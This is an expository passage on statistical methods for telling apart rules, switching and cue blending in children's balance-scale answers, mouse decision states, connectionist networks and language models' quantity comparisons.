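| Class | Typical answers | Average probability of membership |
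|---|---|---|
| Rule I | the side with more weights goes down; distance ignored | 0.95 |
| Rule II | distance considered only when the weights are equal | 0.65 |
| Small distance down | with equal weights, the side with the weights closer in goes down | 0.77 |
| Distance dominant | distance counts for more than the number of weights | 0.67 |
| Addition | the side with the larger sum goes down | 0.65 |
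| Rule IV | all answers correct | 0.75 |
| Three further classes | varied, with no clear rule | 0.56 to 0.63 |

Three of the six rules (small distance down, distance dominant and addition) were not on Siegler's list, and his Rule III did not form a clear class. Jansen and van der Maas had interpreted two of their classes as Rule III or a combination of Rule III and addition. The new analysis had two more classes overall, including three similar to those two, but Hofman and colleagues chose not to interpret any of the three as a distinct rule. Rule I was the only rule whose members the model could classify with near certainty.

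Comparisons between parts of this test provided some of the evidence that children keep to Rule I but may alternate between Rule III and neighbouring rules. The compensation rule, a joint name for the addition rule and the buggy rule, was also stable, and it was among the most common from about age 11. Rule IV was rare. Because of the alternation, Jansen and van der Maas proposed a restricted version of Siegler's overlapping waves, in which some changes of rule are abrupt and others gradual. Jansen and colleagues think the difference between Rules II and III may be one of degree, since children notice distance under both but use it on fewer problems under Rule II. Solution times support this idea, because Rule II children spent unexpectedly long on conflict problems, where the rule as Siegler defined it doesn't require them to consider distance.

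Some of the apparent alternation could be measurement error. If an analysis of half a test identifies a child's rule correctly 80% of the time, a child who never changes rule will be labeled correctly in both halves only 64% of the time. The stability of Rule I is therefore firmer evidence than the instability of Rule II, whose users are harder to identify.

### Stating the strategies in advance

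Latent class analysis finds groups of similar answers, and the researcher then guesses which strategy produced each group. In a latent-mixture model, as the term is used here, the researcher writes down the candidate strategies before the analysis. (Statisticians sometimes use the two names interchangeably.) Each strategy determines what its users should answer, apart from slips, and the model infers which strategy each respondent used.

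In 2019, developmental psychologists tried this on the Gambling-Machine Task. Each question shows two machines with ten balls each. Every ball in a machine pays the same gain, but some balls also carry a loss. The child chooses the more profitable machine or answers that it doesn't matter. In one example, machine A pays 2 points per ball and one ball also loses 10, while machine B pays 4 points per ball and five balls also lose 10. On average, A is worth 2 − 1 = 1 point per ball and B is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so A is correct. A child who looks only at the gain would choose B. One who looks only at how many balls carry a loss would choose A, and one who looks only at the size of the loss would say it doesn't matter.

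The researchers listed 17 strategies:

- calculating the average value, as above
- guessing between the two machines
- 15 sequential strategies, in which the child compares the machines on one cue and moves to another only if they are equal on it

There are 15 sequential strategies because a child could use one cue (3 possibilities), two cues in a fixed order (6) or all three in a fixed order (6). The test had 28 questions.

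In the model, a child gives their strategy's answer with probability 1 − 2ε and each of the other two answers with probability ε. The slip parameter ε differs between children and ranges from 0 to 0.25. Guessers have no slip parameter. The program starts with all 17 strategies equally probable, then calculates how well each one explains a child's answers, averaged over the possible values of ε.

Because of this averaging, the strength of the evidence depends on how much better one strategy fits than another. Suppose a child departs from one sequential strategy on 3 of the 28 questions. A rival strategy with 4 departures is then 12.5 times less probable, and one with 5 is 120 times less probable. Rule assessment would accept or reject all three strategies if they fell on the same side of its cut-off. The calculation also works for a single respondent, whereas latent class analysis needs a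 large sample.

To test the method, the researchers simulated 15 participants for each strategy, 255 in all, with slip parameters drawn at random from the permitted range. The program identified the right strategy for 81.6% of them, compared with about 6% expected by chance. When every simulated participant had an ε of 0.05, it made no mistakes. It estimated individual slip rates less accurately, so the researchers advise using the slip estimates only as group averages. The simulation shows that answers to the 28 questions can be used to distinguish the 17 strategies, but it cannot show that real children use one of them, because every simulated participant was assigned one.

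The real data came from 210 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17. The largest group calculated average values correctly. The next two largest groups looked first at how many balls carried a loss, then at the other two cues, with each group using a different order. On average, children gave their strategy's answer 84% of the time. Calculation became less common with age, while one of the sequential strategies became more common. This fits a theory that people rely more on the gist of a problem, and less on its exact details, as they grow up. On the balance scale task, by contrast, older children use more complex rules.

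The program assigned at least one child to 15 of the 17 strategies, whereas an earlier latent class analysis of the same task had found only six groups. The count of 15 is weak evidence for 15 strategies, though. The six largest groups contained 195 of the 210 children, and the other nine contained only 15. The program misassigned 18% of participants in the simulation, and even a much lower rate would be enough to fill the nine small groups with children who actually used one of the common strategies. Latent class analysis has the opposite bias, because a strategy with two users can never improve the fit enough to offset the BIC penalty for adding a class. All the methods, including rule assessment, agreed on the two largest groups.

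The latent-mixture model described the answers somewhat better than the latent class model. Answers generated from it differed from the children's on 13.5% of questions, compared with 16.7%. Its main weakness is the assumption that each child uses the same strategy on all 28 questions. The researchers note that this assumption fails if children learn during the test or if their strategy depends on the question.

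### Slips or a second strategy?

A respondent who switches between two strategies can look just like one who uses a single strategy carelessly. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question, and a respondent gives rule A's answer on 75% of the diagnostic items, where rules A and B give different answers. The respondent may use only A and slip on 25% of questions, or may never slip but use A on 75% of questions and B on the rest. If the slips or switches occur at random on each question, the probabilities on every diagnostic item are the same under both explanations, 75% for A's answer and 25% for B's, so adding more diagnostic items would not help tell them apart.

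Items on which A and B agree help distinguish slipping from switching, although a researcher looking for the most informative questions might leave them out. A respondent who slips 25% of the time will miss the shared answer on about a quarter of these items, while one who switches between the rules without slipping will always give it. If a respondent gives the shared answer on all 20 such items, that counts strongly against the slip account, because someone who slips 25% of the time would do so with a probability of only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

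Real respondents may do both. Let *e* be the slip rate, *w* the share of questions on which the respondent uses A, and *a* the share of diagnostic items that get A's answer. An answer matches A if the respondent used A without slipping or used B and slipped, so

a = w(1 − e) + (1 − w)e, which gives w = (a − e) / (1 − 2e).

The items on which the rules agree provide an estimate of *e*. If the respondent departs from the shared answer on 5% of them, *w* is (0.75 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 78%. If the figure is 25%, *w* is 100% and there is no sign of a second rule.

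The calculation only works if slips are equally common on both sets of items. On the balance scale, weight problems are easy and nearly every rule gives the right answer. A child who uses one rule throughout might never slip on them but slip often on conflict problems, and the formula would then wrongly imply a second rule. Researchers can avoid this error by matching the items. To compare Rules II and IV, for example, they can use conflict-weight problems, where the two rules give the same answer, and conflict-distance problems, where the answers differ. Both types have more weights on one side and a greater distance on the other.

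When questions have three possible answers, diagnostic items can also help distinguish slips from switching, because slips sometimes produce an answer that neither rule gives and switching never does.

The latent-mixture model does not include switching among its candidates, so it can assign a high probability to a single strategy even when a child switches between two. Suppose two of the gambling strategies, A and B, differ on 12 of the 28 questions. A child follows A on nine of these and B on three, and gives the shared answer on the other 16. The model then favours A over B by more than 100,000 to 1. Yet if a child used only A and slipped three times at random, all three slips would match B's answers on the 12 questions where the strategies differ less than 1% of the time. A high posterior probability shows only that A fits the answers better than the other candidates. To find out whether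 A is adequate, the researcher has to look at where the errors fall or add switching between A and B as a candidate.

### Strategies that persist for a while

The order of the answers is also evidence. Suppose 15 of 20 diagnostic items get A's answer and five get B's. If the five are independent slips that could fall on any item, the chance that they form one unbroken run is about 0.1%. A respondent who switched to rule B for a while and then back would produce such a run.

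Hidden Markov models use this information. At each question *t* the respondent is in a hidden state z_t, which determines how the question x_t leads to the answer y_t. The next state depends on the present one. The probability of a sequence of answers is a sum over all possible sequences of states:

P(y₁, …, y_T) = Σ_z P(z₁) P(y₁ | x₁, z₁) · Π_t≥2 P(z_t | z_t−1) P(y_t | x_t, z_t).

If the respondent stays in a state with probability 0.95 from one question to the next, a visit to that state lasts 20 questions on average. If the next state does not depend on the present one, the order of the answers carries no information, and the formula reduces to the case of switching at random on each question.

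Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2006), in *Learning on the Balance Scale Task*, used a model of this type to study how children's performance on the balance scale changed between test sessions. The states were rules, and the transition probabilities described how children moved between them. The model separates real change from misclassification because it has one set of probabilities for changing rules and another for slipping. In their 2007 report on 420 children, feedback on mistakes moved users of both Rule I and Rule II to other rules, but two weeks later the change had lasted only for children who started with Rule I.

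Researchers have applied hidden Markov models most intensively to mice, which can complete hundreds of trials in a session. Hulsey, Zumwalt and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements*, trained 13 mice to classify sounds or patterns by licking a spout on the left or right. One mouse spent the first five minutes licking left almost regardless of the stimulus. It then ignored 14 trials in a row, went back to licking left for 29 trials, and suddenly began to answer accurately, continuing for about 20 minutes. An overall accuracy score would have averaged these periods together.

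The model they used, known as a GLM-HMM, gives each state its own formula for choices. For a task with two options, the probability of choosing right is

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where *x* is the stimulus, *w* is the weight the animal gives it and *b* is a bias towards one side. Let *x* be 1 for a stimulus on the right and −1 for one on the left. In a state with w = 4 and b = 0, the animal chooses right 98% of the time when it should and 2% when it shouldn't. With w = 0.5 and b = 2 the figures are 92% and 82%, so the stimulus hardly matters. Hulsey and colleagues extended the formula to a third option, not responding.

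They chose the number of states by cross-validation, which means fitting the model to part of the data and testing its predictions on the rest. The best number was between three and five, depending on the mouse. For the mouse described above, a four-state model predicted 78% of the held-out choices and a one-state model predicted 70%. On 13% of trials across all mice, no state had a posterior probability of at least 80%.

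Better prediction alone does not show that the states correspond to anything in the animal. Hulsey and colleagues had independent evidence, as Siegler did with solution times. They measured pupil size and movement just before each stimulus and left these measurements out of the model of choices. A separate program could use the measurements to tell the accurate state from the unresponsive one in 88% of cases. Accurate answers were most likely when the pupils were of intermediate size. The states therefore reflect real changes in arousal, which is also a reason to be cautious about calling them strategies. Always licking left is a heuristic that works on half the trials, but an animal in the unresponsive state has stopped doing the task.

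Mohammadi, Ashwood and Pillow (2025), in *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, asked what causes the switches. In their model, the probability of moving to another state depends on recent choices, stimuli and rewards. They fitted it to 37 mice on a task where the stimulus appeared on one side in 80% of trials for a stretch, then mostly on the other. The mice's choices followed the stimulus closely in two of the four states and mainly favoured one side in the other two. Recent choices and stimuli predicted movement between the left-biased and right-biased states. Mice that had recently received more reward were more likely to leave the states in which they followed the stimulus, perhaps because they were no longer thirsty.

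In the biased states, the mice made little use of the stimulus, but their accuracy stayed high because they tended to use the bias that matched the current stretch. A mouse that always chose left during a left-heavy stretch would be right 80% of the time without looking at the screen.

Mohammadi and colleagues chose four states because four came close to the best fit and they found four easier to interpret than five. The states themselves may be more robust than their number. *Diurnal rhythms of choice*, a study of rats, replaced the formula for choices with a model in which evidence builds up until the animal decides. The two models divided the trials into similar states and predicted choices about equally well, so the choices alone gave little reason to prefer either account of behavior within a state.

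Such models can be hard to fit when their formulas are complicated. In *Latent Variable Sequence Identification for Cognitive Models with Neural Network Estimators*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by simulating thousands of respondents with known hidden states and training a neural network to recover those states from the answers. They then apply the network to data from real animals. The method depends on the simulated respondents resembling the real ones.

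### When the respondent is a language model

Evaluators of language models have to choose what counts as one respondent, which is obvious in studies of children. This choice determines which mixtures the analysis can find.

If each model is a respondent, latent class analysis sorts the models into classes. It can show that some models use rule A and others use rule B, but a model that switches between rules will appear only as an odd member of some class or as a class of its own. The method also needs hundreds of respondents, and models that share ancestors or training data are not independent. The 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained come close to a suitable sample, but evaluators rarely have such a sample.

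An evaluator can instead give one model the same questions under many prompt formats and treat each format as a respondent. If three quarters of the formats always lead to rule A and the rest always lead to rule B, the pooled answers split 75 to 25, even though the model never switches rules within a format. Someone deploying the model with a single format needs to know which rule that format leads to, and the pooled split doesn't show this.

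The smallest unit is the single sample, one run of the model on one question. An evaluator can ask a model the same question a hundred times without it remembering earlier attempts, which is impossible with children. Suppose A's answer again makes up 75% of the total. The model may give A's answer every time on three quarters of the questions and B's every time on the rest, so its strategy depends on the input. Or it may give A's answer in about 75 of 100 samples on every question, so the variation arises between samples. Repeating each question distinguishes these cases. At temperature zero, however, a hundred repetitions usually give the same answer and count as one observation. Repeated samples also cannot replace the 20 different items in the test for slips, since a model may make the same mistake every time it gets a particular question.

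Evaluators normally ask each question in a fresh conversation. The network's weights stay fixed and its input doesn't include the earlier questions, so no fatigue, satiety or learning carries over from one answer to the next. A hidden Markov model therefore has no carryover to detect. Any run of B answers reflects the order in which the evaluator arranged the questions, and shuffling them would remove it.

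Giving each item a fresh conversation also removes some of the correlations between answers that latent class analysis needs. Suppose a model picks a rule at the start of each conversation, A with probability 75% and B otherwise, and keeps it. Given four diagnostic items in one conversation, it would answer all four by A in 75% of conversations and all four by B in 25%. A model that picks a rule afresh for every item would answer all four by A in only 32% of conversations and all four by B in 0.4%. When each item has its own conversation, both models give A's answer 75% of the time on every item, independently, and no statistical method can tell them apart. A blend could also produce these percentages without any choice of rule, since two logits that differ by 1.1 give probabilities of 75% and 25%.

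Putting several questions into one conversation connects the answers again, so hidden Markov models can be used again. But the model's earlier answers are now part of its input, and it may repeat an approach simply because it appears there. The evaluator can test for this by replacing an earlier answer that follows strategy A with one that follows strategy B. If this makes the model more likely to follow B on the next question, at least part of its consistency comes from the conversation, and it may mix its strategies differently when given each question alone.

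## Can one smooth mechanism be mistaken for several rules?

A neural network is a better test of rule assessment and latent class analysis than a child is, because researchers know how the network works and can check whether these methods have found the right strategies. In *Parallel distributed processing*, the cognitive scientist James McClelland described a small network from 1989 that learned the balance scale task from examples. The network contains no rules, only connections whose strengths change slightly with each round of training, yet its answers seemed to pass through Siegler's rules in order. Psychologists argued for the next two decades about what this meant for children, and their argument also shows how far their methods can be trusted.

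### A network without rules

The network McClelland and Jenkins describe has 20 input units. For each side, five units represent the number of weights (1 to 5) and five represent their distance (1 to 5). Two hidden units receive only the weight inputs, and two others receive only the distance inputs. All four feed two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down", whose activations lie between 0 and 1. If one output exceeds the other by more than 0.333, the network predicts that the side with the higher output will go down. Otherwise it predicts "balance".

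McClelland trained the network on the 625 problems that these inputs allow. Problems with equal distances appeared five or ten times as often as the others, because he assumed that children have more experience with weight than with distance. After every 100 training problems, he tested the network on 24 problems like Siegler's. Over four runs, excluding an initial period, its answers met the criteria for one of Siegler's rules on 85% of tests, close to the roughly 90% for children. Its answers first fit Rule I, then briefly Rule II, and then Rule III and sometimes Rule IV.

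The stages come partly from the way the network learns. The training procedure changes each connection in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. Suppose the distance signal passes through two connections in a row, with strengths *u* and *v*, so that its effect on the output is u · v. A small change in *u* then changes the output in proportion to *v*. If both strengths are 0.1, the same error changes each of them only a twentieth as much as it would if both were 2. Learning about distance therefore starts slowly and speeds up as the connections strengthen. The slow part doesn't show in the answers to distance problems, because the distance signal has no effect on them until it crosses the 0.333 threshold.

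McClelland and Jenkins showed that the network was changing while it still followed Rule I. Early in the Rule I period, training on conflict problems made its answers worse and closer to random. Late in the period, a single pass through the conflict problems moved it to Rule II. Siegler had found a similar difference between 5-year-olds and 8-year-olds who all used Rule I. Rule assessment therefore gives the same label to a child who is ready to learn about distance and one who is not.

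### What latent class analysis found

In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, Jansen and van der Maas fitted latent class models to the answers of 484 pupils in grades 7 and 8, and to simulated answers from McClelland's network. The models fitted the pupils' answers. Some of the pupils' rules were not on Siegler's list, and none of the pupils had acquired the correct rule. The models did not fit the network's answers, and Jansen and van der Maas concluded that rules could not describe its behaviour.

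Here the statistical test detected a difference that rule assessment had missed. The result is good evidence that the network was a poor model of these pupils, but weaker evidence that the pupils used distinct rules, because a latent class model can also fit a population with no classes.

Suppose that children differ smoothly in their chance of solving a distance problem, with every value from 0 to 100% equally common, and that each child gets five such problems. A model with three classes can match the distribution of their answers exactly. In that model, about 28% of children have an 11% chance of solving each problem, 44% have a 50% chance, and 28% have an 89% chance. Each sequence of right and wrong answers is as likely under one description as under the other, and under both, each score from zero to five occurs in one sixth of the children. A researcher might call the low class Rule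 I with some slips, the high class Rule II with some slips, and the middle class a group in transition.

Testing more children would not expose the mistake. A longer test would show that three classes are too few, but the researcher could then add a fourth, and four classes match the same smooth population exactly on seven problems.

### The exchange of 2007

In *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, Quinlan, van der Maas and Jansen (2007) extended the criticism to cascade-correlation networks, which add hidden units as they learn. They applied latent class analysis to the networks' answers and reported that the networks seemed unable to master torque. The networks also learned some human rules, but others that they learned had never been seen in people.

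In *Rule following and rule use in the balance-scale task*, Shultz and Takane (2007) argued that the unfamiliar rules might have been a product of the analysis. Drawing on simulations and earlier psychological studies, they argued that latent class analysis tends to find small, unreliable classes that are hard to interpret, which researchers should discount. They also complained that a preoccupation with rules leads researchers to neglect what rules don't explain. One disputed example is the torque-difference effect, in which children tend to do better on problems of the same type when the torques on the two sides differ more.

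van der Maas, Quinlan and Jansen (2007), in *Towards better computational models of the balance scale task*, replied with new simulations in which latent class analysis detected small classes reliably. They also pointed out that rule assessment is similar to a very restricted latent class model, so going back to it would not avoid the problem.

Both sides were partly right about small classes. Hofman and colleagues cite a later simulation study in which the analysis recovered the correct number of classes and assigned respondents to them correctly, but its estimates of answer probabilities were imprecise for classes with 20 members. If 10 of 20 members solve a problem, the estimate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points, so the true probability could easily be 35% or 65%. A researcher could therefore correctly identify such a class without knowing what rule its members follow. The claim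 that networks use unfamiliar rules depends on these answer probabilities, so it is convincing only if the classes are large.

Neither this study nor the reply settles how often the analysis finds classes in a smooth population, where respondents differ only by degree. Researchers show that a method detects small classes by simulating respondents who belong to them. To find out how often it finds classes that don't exist, they would need to simulate a smooth population.

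The claim about torque led to a new model in Dandurand and Shultz (2009), *Modeling Acquisition of a Torque Rule on the Balance-scale Task*. They note that only 200 of the 625 problems are difficult conflict problems and that the addition rule solves 148 of those, so a network that learns from typical examples rarely sees a problem that requires multiplication. A network they trained on such examples went through the first three stages but did badly on problems that require torque. They then added a second network that could use a ready-made torque function, in imitation of a school science lesson. The combined system solved over 90% of the held-out torque problems.

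This refutes a general claim that neural networks cannot follow the torque rule, but Quinlan and colleagues were right about networks that learn only from typical examples. Unlike McClelland's system, the new one actually switches between two procedures.

### Sudden jumps from gradual change

Some of the best evidence that children change rules abruptly came from an experiment Jansen and van der Maas published in 2001. They gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a series of distance problems in which the difference in distance grew from one peg to five and then shrank back to one. A child who keeps to Rule I answers "balance" every time, and a child who keeps to Rule II always answers correctly.

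During the series, 26 children changed from "balance" to the correct answer as the difference grew, and kept giving it until the end. Seven others changed back to "balance", but only at a smaller difference than the one at which they had first answered correctly. This delay is called hysteresis, and several researchers had treated it as sufficient evidence of a discontinuous change. Another 11 children changed back at the same difference, as we would expect from a child who responds only to large differences.

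McClelland's original network produced only the last pattern, because nothing in it changes during a test. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, had replicated the network and criticised it for lacking such signs of abrupt change. Schapiro and McClelland, in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition in the balance scale task*, therefore made two additions. They added random noise to the processing, and they gave the hidden units an adjustable gain, *g*, which controls how strongly they respond to their total input:

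activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−g · input)).

Weight and distance have separate gains, and both start at 1. After each problem, the program treats the network's answer as correct and adjusts the gains to make the output more definite. Like the children, the network gets no feedback on whether its answers are right.

A simplified version with one unit shows how this can produce a jump. Let the input be 0.6 times the distance difference, and let the answer be "balance" unless the activation exceeds 0.667. At a difference of one peg the activation is 0.646, so the answer is "balance". At two pegs it is 0.769, so the answer is correct. If this correct answer raises the gain from 1 to 1.2, the activation at one peg becomes 0.673, just above the threshold. When the difference shrinks back to one peg, the unit now gives the correct answer instead of "balance". A rise of only a fifth in sensitivity to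 distance therefore makes the child seem to have moved from Rule I to Rule II.

Schapiro and McClelland tested 30 networks at 56 points in training, for a total of 1,680 tests. The patterns were about as common as in the children:

| Pattern in the distance series | Children | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the correct answer and keeps it | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Changes back at a smaller difference (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
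| Changes back at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |

These results show that neither a sudden jump nor hysteresis is sufficient evidence of a discrete change of rule, but they do not show that every child changed gradually. Eleven children first answered correctly at a difference of four or five pegs and kept doing so, but no network jumped at four, and the networks could not represent a difference of five.

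Tests before and after the series also show more abrupt changes in children than in networks. Rule I predicts a score of 1 on these tests and Rule II a score of 4. Of the 54 children who started at 1 and improved, 31 ended at 2 or 3, but 20 (37%) went straight to 4. About 11% of the improvements in the networks were jumps of this kind, and extra noise did not produce more of them. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may use explicit rules.

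They also found that Jansen and van der Maas's latent class analysis of these tests had given a misleading picture of the change. It put 39% of children in the Rule II class before the series and 32% afterwards, although scores had risen. Jansen and van der Maas had fitted separate classes to each test, so "Rule II" meant something slightly different each time. The share in Rule II rose from 39% to 50% when the first test's classes were applied to both tests, and from 24% to 32% when the second test's classes were used.

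### Rules, weighted sums and a hybrid

Hofman and colleagues turned the competing theories into statistical models that they could fit to children's answers. Their rule-based model is a latent class model in which all problems of the same type have the same answer probabilities within a class. For each problem type, the probability that a member of class *c* gives answer *r* is

P(r | c) = e^(β_rc) / Σ_s e^(β_sc),

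where the sum runs over the three possible answers and β is fixed at 0 for one of them.

The weighted-sum model has no classes. It assumes that each child combines the two cues:

θ = α · Δw + (1 − α) · Δd.

Here Δw is the number of weights on the right minus the number on the left, Δd is the same difference for distance, and α is the importance the child gives to weight. The child answers "right" if θ is greater than a personal threshold *C*, "left" if θ is less than −*C*, and "balance" otherwise.

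This one formula can produce the same answers as several rules. With α = 0.5 and a threshold of zero, it is the addition rule. If α is 0.9 and the beam has five pegs on each side, θ lies between 0.1 and 0.4 in size on distance problems, depending on the difference in distance. On conflict problems, the heavier side wins by at least 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A child with a threshold of 0.45 therefore follows Rule I perfectly, and a child with a threshold of 0.05 follows Rule II perfectly. If the threshold falls gradually from 0.45 to 0.05, the child first responds to a difference of four pegs, then also to three, then two, then one. Rule assessment would classify this as a change of rule, although α and the formula had stayed the same.

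The hybrid model keeps the classes but lets the answers within a class depend on the size of the torque difference, x_i:

P(r | c, x_i) = e^(β_rc + γ_rc · x_i) / Σ_s e^(β_sc + γ_sc · x_i).

If every γ is zero, this model reduces to the rule-based model. For conflict problems that balance, x_i is the difference in weights, because the torques are equal.

Hofman and colleagues fitted these models to data from the paper-and-pencil test and from an online game called Math Garden. The game gave children 20 seconds per problem, showed them immediately whether they were right, and rewarded correct answers.

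| | Paper test | Online game |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the dataset | 779 | 808 |
| Classes | 9 | 4 |
| BIC, rule-based model | 12,152 | 9,510 |
| BIC, hybrid model | 12,315 | 9,461 |
| Children who used only weight (α = 1) | 36% | 4% |
| Children who used only distance (α = 0) | 2% | 6% |

Judged by BIC, where lower is better, the rule-based model did better on the paper test and the hybrid did better on the online game. The online comparison included the 566 children who understood the task and had answered all the selected problems. None of the four online classes matched Rule I, Rule II or Rule IV, and the average probability of class membership was only 0.58 to 0.64. The children seemed to differ by degree in how they combined weight and distance.

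The rules gave the most economical summary of the paper data, but they left out a real effect of cue strength. By Hofman and colleagues' count, the hybrid had 64 more quantities to estimate, which added a penalty of 64 × ln(779), or about 426 points. Its score was only 163 points worse, so the extra quantities must have improved the fit by about 263 points. If they had no real effect, we would expect an improvement of about 64. On conflict-distance problems that the addition rule solves, even children in the class that resembled Rules I and II did better when the torques differed more.

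Hofman and colleagues estimated the weighted-sum model's α and *C* for each child and looked at how the values were distributed, rather than comparing the model with the others by BIC. They expected a single peak in α if children differed only by degree. The paper data had a large peak at 1, a small one at 0 and a broad group around 0.5, so they concluded that the model needed a rule-based component.

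The peak at α = 1 is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates used only conflict problems. If the weights on the two sides differ by at least one and the distances by at most four, every α above 0.8 predicts the same answers when the threshold is near zero. A child who gives distance a little importance would then give the same answers as one who ignores it. Hofman and colleagues say that the peak also includes users of Rule II, who consider distance when the weights are equal.

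It is also unclear why the two datasets differ. Time pressure and feedback may have encouraged children to combine the cues, but the online players were younger on average, and many had already played hundreds of rounds. An experiment that randomly assigned similar children to the two formats could separate these explanations.

### Varying the strength of the cues

The hybrid model suggests a more direct test for a blend. Take problems on which weight favours the left side and distance favours the right, keep the weights the same, and vary the distance. To keep the formulas simple, suppose that "left" and "right" are the only possible answers. If a respondent adds up the two cues, the probability of choosing right is

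P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b · x − a · y)),

where *x* and *y* are the strengths of the distance and weight cues, and *b* and *a* are the importance given to them. This probability rises gradually with *x*.

Suppose the respondent switches between following distance and following weight, and sometimes slips. The earlier formula for this case contains only the slip rate and the share of each strategy. If neither depends on cue strength, the proportion of "right" answers should stay the same however strong the distance cue is. The table compares a blend with b = 1 and a · y = 3 to a respondent who switches half the time.

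| Strength of the distance cue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend: chooses right | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Switching: chooses right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both respondents answer "right" half the time overall, so their pooled answers look the same. Asking each one 20 questions at strength 1 and 20 at strength 5 would probably distinguish them. The blend should answer "right" about 2 times at strength 1 and 18 times at strength 5, while the respondent that switches should answer "right" about 10 times at both.

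The test has to use one respondent's answers, because a group average can hide abrupt changes in individuals. Pooling a language model's answers across prompt formats could also make abrupt changes look like a blend.

The test also fails if the choice of strategy depends on cue strength. In the table, a respondent who follows distance with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(x − 3)) and weight otherwise would produce the same percentages as the blend. Later models show how a rule could produce effects of cue salience, which *A Cascade-Correlation Model of Balance Scale Phenomena* describes as particularly hard to capture in symbolic models. Schapiro and McClelland explain that the program in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003) considers distance only when the difference is noticeable enough. It either uses distance or ignores it, but is more likely to use it when the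 difference is larger.

Dandurand and Shultz's system, another example, combines an intuitive network, a torque network, and a third network that estimates how reliable the intuitive network's answer will be, using the torque difference among other information. If this estimate is below 0.95, the system uses the torque network instead. The intuitive network answered 60% of problems on a test like Siegler's but only 9% of those that require torque. The system switches strategies, but how often it uses each one depends on the problem, so a researcher who expected constant proportions would wrongly rule out switching.

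Constant proportions can be misleading too. A respondent might register only which side has the greater distance, not how much greater it is, and add a fixed amount of support for that side. Its choices would not change with the size of the difference, even though it is blending cues. Proportions that stay near 0 or 100% are also uninformative, because one cue may be too strong for the other to matter within the range tested.

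Gradual change can also come from misreading the problem. Someone who always follows distance may overlook a difference of one peg but not a difference of four. If the same errors appear on distance problems, where the weights are equal, the gradual change on conflict problems need not come from combining weight and distance.

When strategy choice depends on cue strength, asking for a numerical answer can help distinguish switching from blending. McClelland and Jenkins describe experiments by Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson in which participants saw weights on one side of a beam and chose how many to put at a fixed distance on the other side to balance it. Suppose four weights are on peg 3 and the participant has to balance them from peg 2. Someone who considers only weight will choose four, and someone who compares torques will choose six. A person who switches between these strategies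 will sometimes choose four and sometimes six, while a person who blends the cues could choose five every time. Participants' answers became more sensitive to distance from age 9 to 20, but McClelland and Jenkins could not tell whether more people had started to use distance or whether each person gave it more importance. Individual answers could help decide this, because both explanations can produce an average of five.

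## What do a language model's answers reveal about its strategies?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so we can measure how strongly it prefers one option over another. This makes it easier to test how cues combine in models than in children. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* measures these preferences on a task that resembles the balance scale, except that the two cues are a number and a unit of measurement.

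### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

In this question 110 is the larger number, but the metre is the larger unit. The correct answer is 1.2 m, because 110 cm is only 1.1 m. On a logarithmic scale the comparison becomes a sum. If r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in metres, the quantity margin is

QM = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂),

with logarithms to base 10. The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive and smaller if it is negative. Here the number difference is log 110 − log 1.2 = 1.96, and the unit difference is log 0.01 − log 1 = −2. The margin is therefore −0.04. The numbers favour 110 cm almost as strongly as the units favour 1.2 m.

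The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning. All became less accurate as the margin approached zero. In one test, accuracy was 100% when one quantity was 10 to 100 times the other, but 75% to 79% when the larger quantity was at most 1.6 times the smaller (a margin between −0.2 and 0.2).

At least two strategies could explain this drop. A model that adds up conflicting cues would fail mostly near the boundary, but so would one that converts both quantities to metres and makes small random errors. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tried to predict how strongly the model preferred one answer on each question. They measured the preference *m* as the average log-probability of the tokens in the first answer minus the same average for the second.

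They then fitted surrogate models, which are simple models that predict a language model's answers from chosen cues. Each surrogate has the form

m̂ = β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + …,

where the *c*'s are the cues and the β's are their weights. Each set of cues represents a different hypothesis about what drives the language model's preference. The researchers chose the weights by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. They used 20,000 comparisons for fitting and 5,000 others for testing. The score is the share of variance explained,

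R² = 1 − Σ(m − m̂)² / Σ(m − m̄)²,

where m̄ is the average preference. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

One surrogate uses only the signs of the two differences, meaning which number and which unit is larger. It therefore predicts the same preference for 110 cm versus 1.2 m as for 130 cm versus 1.2 m, although the correct answers differ. The table gives results for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba.

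| Cues in the surrogate | R², all questions | R², margin within ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| All heuristic cues tested | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Near the boundary, the correct quantity explains about 2% of the variance in the model's preference, while the two signs explain about 76%. Simpler cues do not account for this, since surrogates that replace the number difference with the difference in first digits or in the number of digits explain at most 19% of the variance there.

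However, the 2% figure exaggerates the contrast. A model that has worked out the margin might switch sharply from one answer to the other when the margin is zero, and a straight line fitted to the whole range would miss that jump. Small neural networks can learn such a jump. When the researchers used them as surrogates, the margin explained 36% of the variance near the boundary, and the two differences together explained 74%. The gap is still large, so the preference depends on more than the margin.

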